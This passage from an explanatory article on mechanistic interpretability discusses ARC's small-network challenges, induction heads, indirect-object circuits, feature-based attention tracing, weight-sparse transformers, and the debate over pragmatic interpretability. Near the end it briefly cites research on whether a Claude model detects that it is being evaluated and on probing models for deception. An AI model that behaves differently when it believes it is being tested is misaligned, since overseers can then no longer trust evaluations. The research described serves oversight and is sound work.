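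ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99 per cent accurate. But this network needs 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to any of them. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC couldn't explain have dense connections to the others. ARC also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximate descriptions, so it couldn't turn them into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. It posed this as an open challenge and said a solution would be a major breakthrough.

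### Attempts since then

Martin Keane attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. In his account, the hidden vector moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A second signal, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane also found that once we know which neurons are active at each step, the whole calculation is linear, with a different matrix for each pair of positions.

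This covers much more of the network's behaviour than the five neurons do. But when Keane set all but the two largest numbers to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from the other eight, and an account that leaves them out can't predict how often the network fails. None of the later posts listed on ARC's blog announces a solution.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method starts with the means and variances of the inputs and calculates how these and more complex statistics change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing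 budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

Random weights suit this method because they contain no learned procedure, so assuming a lack of structure is usually safe. An explanation of a trained network has to account for its structure. A researcher at ARC wrote in a 2026 overview that the group didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

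### Puzzles with a looser standard

Bau Lab, a research group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, publishes small trained transformers as monthly puzzles. *Max of List*, from April 2026, includes a one-layer network that finds the largest of several digits and a two-layer network that finds the largest of several two-digit numbers. The two-layer network reads each digit as a separate token. Entrants submit a notebook that explains the algorithm with clear reasoning and plots, but they don't have to prove or estimate the network's accuracy.

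The network in *Count Unique Tokens*, from May, reads ten symbols, each a letter from a to j, and outputs how many different letters appear. It is an attention-only transformer with 9,600 parameters and two layers of four heads, and it made no errors on held-out tests. According to one solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* (2026), each second-layer head counts its own group of symbols. One head handles only b. It attends to b if b is present and to the start marker if not, and the difference between its outputs in these two cases makes the count 1 higher when b is present.

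Another head counts c, e, i and j by attending less to the start marker. Attention to the start marker pushes the answer towards low counts, and each distinct symbol from this group weakens that attention, which raises the answer by about 1. The dark column over the start marker is therefore part of how the head counts, not only an attention sink.

Replacing a head's output with its average made every answer wrong when the head's symbols were present, but had no effect when they were absent. This is strong evidence for the division of labour. The network is 22 times as large as the one ARC failed to explain, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. However, the standards for an explanation also differ. Gross and colleagues' standard would also require a proof that small errors in the four heads' contributions rarely add up to a wrong count.

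### Whether these standards ask too much

One objection is that people can understand a mechanism without being able to calculate its failure rate. Anyone who knows that a network attends to larger numbers and copies them can predict nearly all of its answers, and also that 30, 30, 30, 31 will be a close call. The weak guarantee from a short proof is therefore little evidence that the network is poorly understood.

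An explanation that no person could follow can also meet ARC's standard. ARC expects that the explanation of a network may be as large and hard to read as the network itself, and that an algorithm would use it to produce the estimate. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

ARC wants such estimates mainly because sampling is hopeless for rare failures. Suppose a disastrous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take around 10¹⁸ random runs to see it happen. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC also thinks that confusion about what "full understanding" means has led researchers to neglect slightly complex networks in favour of partial explanations of huge ones.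 A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that matching sampling could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

The argument about rare failures is convincing for anyone who needs to know how often a network will fail. It doesn't show that a researcher needs the same estimate to find out what a head does or to repair a mistake. But the 432-parameter network hasn't been completely explained even by a looser standard, since it gets about one list in 21 wrong and the published accounts don't explain which ones.

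## Do readings from small models hold for large ones?

Researchers study small networks because they are feasible to take apart, but most hope to learn about much larger ones. The induction head is the best-supported case of a finding that carries over. Elhage and colleagues worked out its mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs, and other groups have since looked for it in models with billions of parameters.

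### Induction heads and in-context learning

In one sense of the term, in-context learning means that a language model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more preceding text to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

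Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. In those with more than one layer, the drop in loss from early to late tokens in the context grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change. This is only a correlation, and for the largest models it is based on about 15 copies saved over the whole of training. The researchers acknowledged that other useful combinations of heads might form at the same time.

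Two of the experiments in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" were causal. The first gave small models smeared keys, which make induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The second ablated heads in models of up to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result was less conclusive for small models with MLPs, where heads and MLPs can produce an effect jointly. The paper has no ablations for its full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and it rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as "medium" and correlational.

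The meaning of "induction head" also changed between the small models and the large ones. Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace the mechanism through the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit. Some heads that meet this definition do more, such as one in the 13-billion-parameter model that follows a sentence's translation by attending to the word in the other language that should come next. There is also evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that copy a position and add one, which is the alternative procedure that produces the same heat map. Finding an induction head in a large model therefore shows what the head does on repeated text, but not how.

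### Which heads matter for learning from examples

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task, such as giving a word's opposite. To score how strongly a head acts as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

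A comparison of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. However, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Removing induction heads might therefore do damage only because some of them also carry task information.

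To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

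On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, and induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though their lead shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. The few-shot comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, though most of the test tasks were different, and selected induction heads only by their attention to random tokens.

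In saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no induction head had started out with a high function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

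Induction heads still matter in larger models when the task depends on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The reading of what induction heads do has therefore held up better than the claim that they explain in-context learning in general.

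### The same task with 26 heads and with two

Researchers call the name-completion task mentioned earlier indirect object identification. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does it and found a circuit of 26 heads:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Two of them are induction heads, which here supply a position instead of predicting the next word.
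2. Other heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads.
3. The name-mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and copy the name they attend to.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the logit gap between the two names kept 87 per cent of its size. But the circuit failed a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the gap changes by the same amount in both. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by up to 87 per cent of the original gap. Removing all the name-mover heads from the full model shrank the gap by only 5 per cent, because backup heads, which make up eight of the circuit's 26 heads, took over.

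The researchers correctly predicted a failure from the circuit. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent.

A network trained only on this task can be far smaller. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the sentences to sequences such as "John Mary Mary", with a marker at each end, and the network has to output "John" after the final marker. A one-layer model with two heads, no MLPs and an eight-dimensional residual stream solved the task perfectly. One head mainly raises the scores of both names, while the other raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If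 each effect has a size of 1, the right name scores 2 and the wrong one 0. With a single head, the model gave each name a probability of about 50 per cent.

The heat maps in this study need careful interpretation. Adhikari reports that the second head always attends to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. This can't be true of every sequence in a one-layer model, because a name's attention score depends only on the name and its position. Changing the third name therefore can't change the ratio between the weights on the first two. Averages over many sequences can still show the reported pattern if the head gives some names higher scores than others.

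Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be complicated because those models have to learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but comparing the small network with GPT-2 doesn't isolate this cause, because the small network also has a much easier task. It sees six names in fixed positions, and its training data contained all 60 possible sequences, whereas GPT-2 has to find the names in ordinary sentences. GPT-2 eliminates the repeated name mostly by steering attention away from it, while the small network subtracts from the name's logit. The small network shows that a simple circuit with two heads can do the task, but those heads are the wrong thing to look for in GPT-2.

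### Heads with several jobs

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives some evidence that training on many tasks shapes the circuits. The researchers found the name circuit again in the larger GPT-2 medium, then examined a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. About 78 per cent of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. The main difference was that the heads that suppress the repeated name did not help with colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

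Large models can be easier to explain when tasks share heads, since understanding one head helps explain several tasks. But a head's role in one task doesn't fully describe it, and its inputs can vary even within that task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They split every head's QK matrix into individual directions and removed earlier components' contributions along those directions until the head stopped attending to its target.

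In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. If the right answer is the second name in "Jack and Kelly", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name-mover head uses that mark. If the answer is the first name, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the prompt. A single circuit diagram for the task can therefore combine several procedures.

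Language models wrote and judged the descriptions of these signals. The descriptions fitted relevant text significantly better than random text for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest percentage, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

### Attention scores made of many features

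A large model's residual stream can represent far more features than it has dimensions, so most features share directions with others. Researchers try to separate them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used these features to explain attention scores. If the vector at the attending position is the sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector at the attended position is the sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then before scaling

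score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ fᵢ M gⱼᵀ

where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This is the same algebra that splits an induction head's score into four terms, with many more terms.

They applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". As in the two-layer models, earlier heads record at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt", and later heads then attend to "Sally" and copy it. But the later heads match categories as well as particular tokens. Part of their score comes from matching any name, and part from matching names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

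In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently to the same score. One paired "Mary" with the token that had followed "Mary", which is ordinary induction, and the other paired two features for the names of aunts and uncles. A heat map shows only their combined effect. The explanation also involves more than one head. When Kamath and colleagues held the other heads' attention fixed, they got the same result by altering fewer than half as many heads, so some heads had probably been compensating for the altered ones. Another method from the Transformer Circuits Thread accordingly assigns each feature its own weighted mixture of several heads' attention patterns.

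These are case studies, and the method explains the scores but not directly the competition between positions in the softmax, where a head may attend to one word mainly because something else suppresses another. In some places, the part of the vector that the method failed to reconstruct was large enough to hide the mechanism. Even so, researchers first found the outline in a toy model, and the intervention supports it in a network where nobody could have read it directly from the weights.

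### Training models to be readable

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the activations in the rest of the model were held at their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

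One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that the token is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

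Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head with nearly uniform attention averages a signal for open brackets, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. (The bracket counter that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids this by comparing the brackets with the start marker's share.) The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that a reading can carry over, although the dense models could be making the same mistake through a different mechanism.

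Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

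Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Work on small sparse models has continued. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents evidence that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

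### Full explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. Neel Nanda, whose analysis of modular addition was one of the early successes, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, where adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends trying prompting, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning before inventing new methods.

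In July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he was a "big convert" to probes and wanted a portfolio of imperfect methods. On this view, a partial explanation that helps detect a dangerous model is more useful than a complete explanation of a model that can only sort lists. The slow progress on ARC's AlgZoo networks supports this, because a method that can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters won't explain one with billions any time soon.

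*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the test distorts the research. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if they must beat less demanding methods that treat the model as a black box, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A proxy task also covers only the situations its designers thought of, so a probe could work in those and fail in others, as Friedman and colleagues' compressed bracket networks did.

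Gao and colleagues still see a possible way to reach the ambitious goal. They propose building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and using them to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They also suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow subject such as deception, which is closer to the pragmatists' aim. But they concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Neither side has ruled this out, but the pragmatic programme has the advantage that it can succeed even if this is true.
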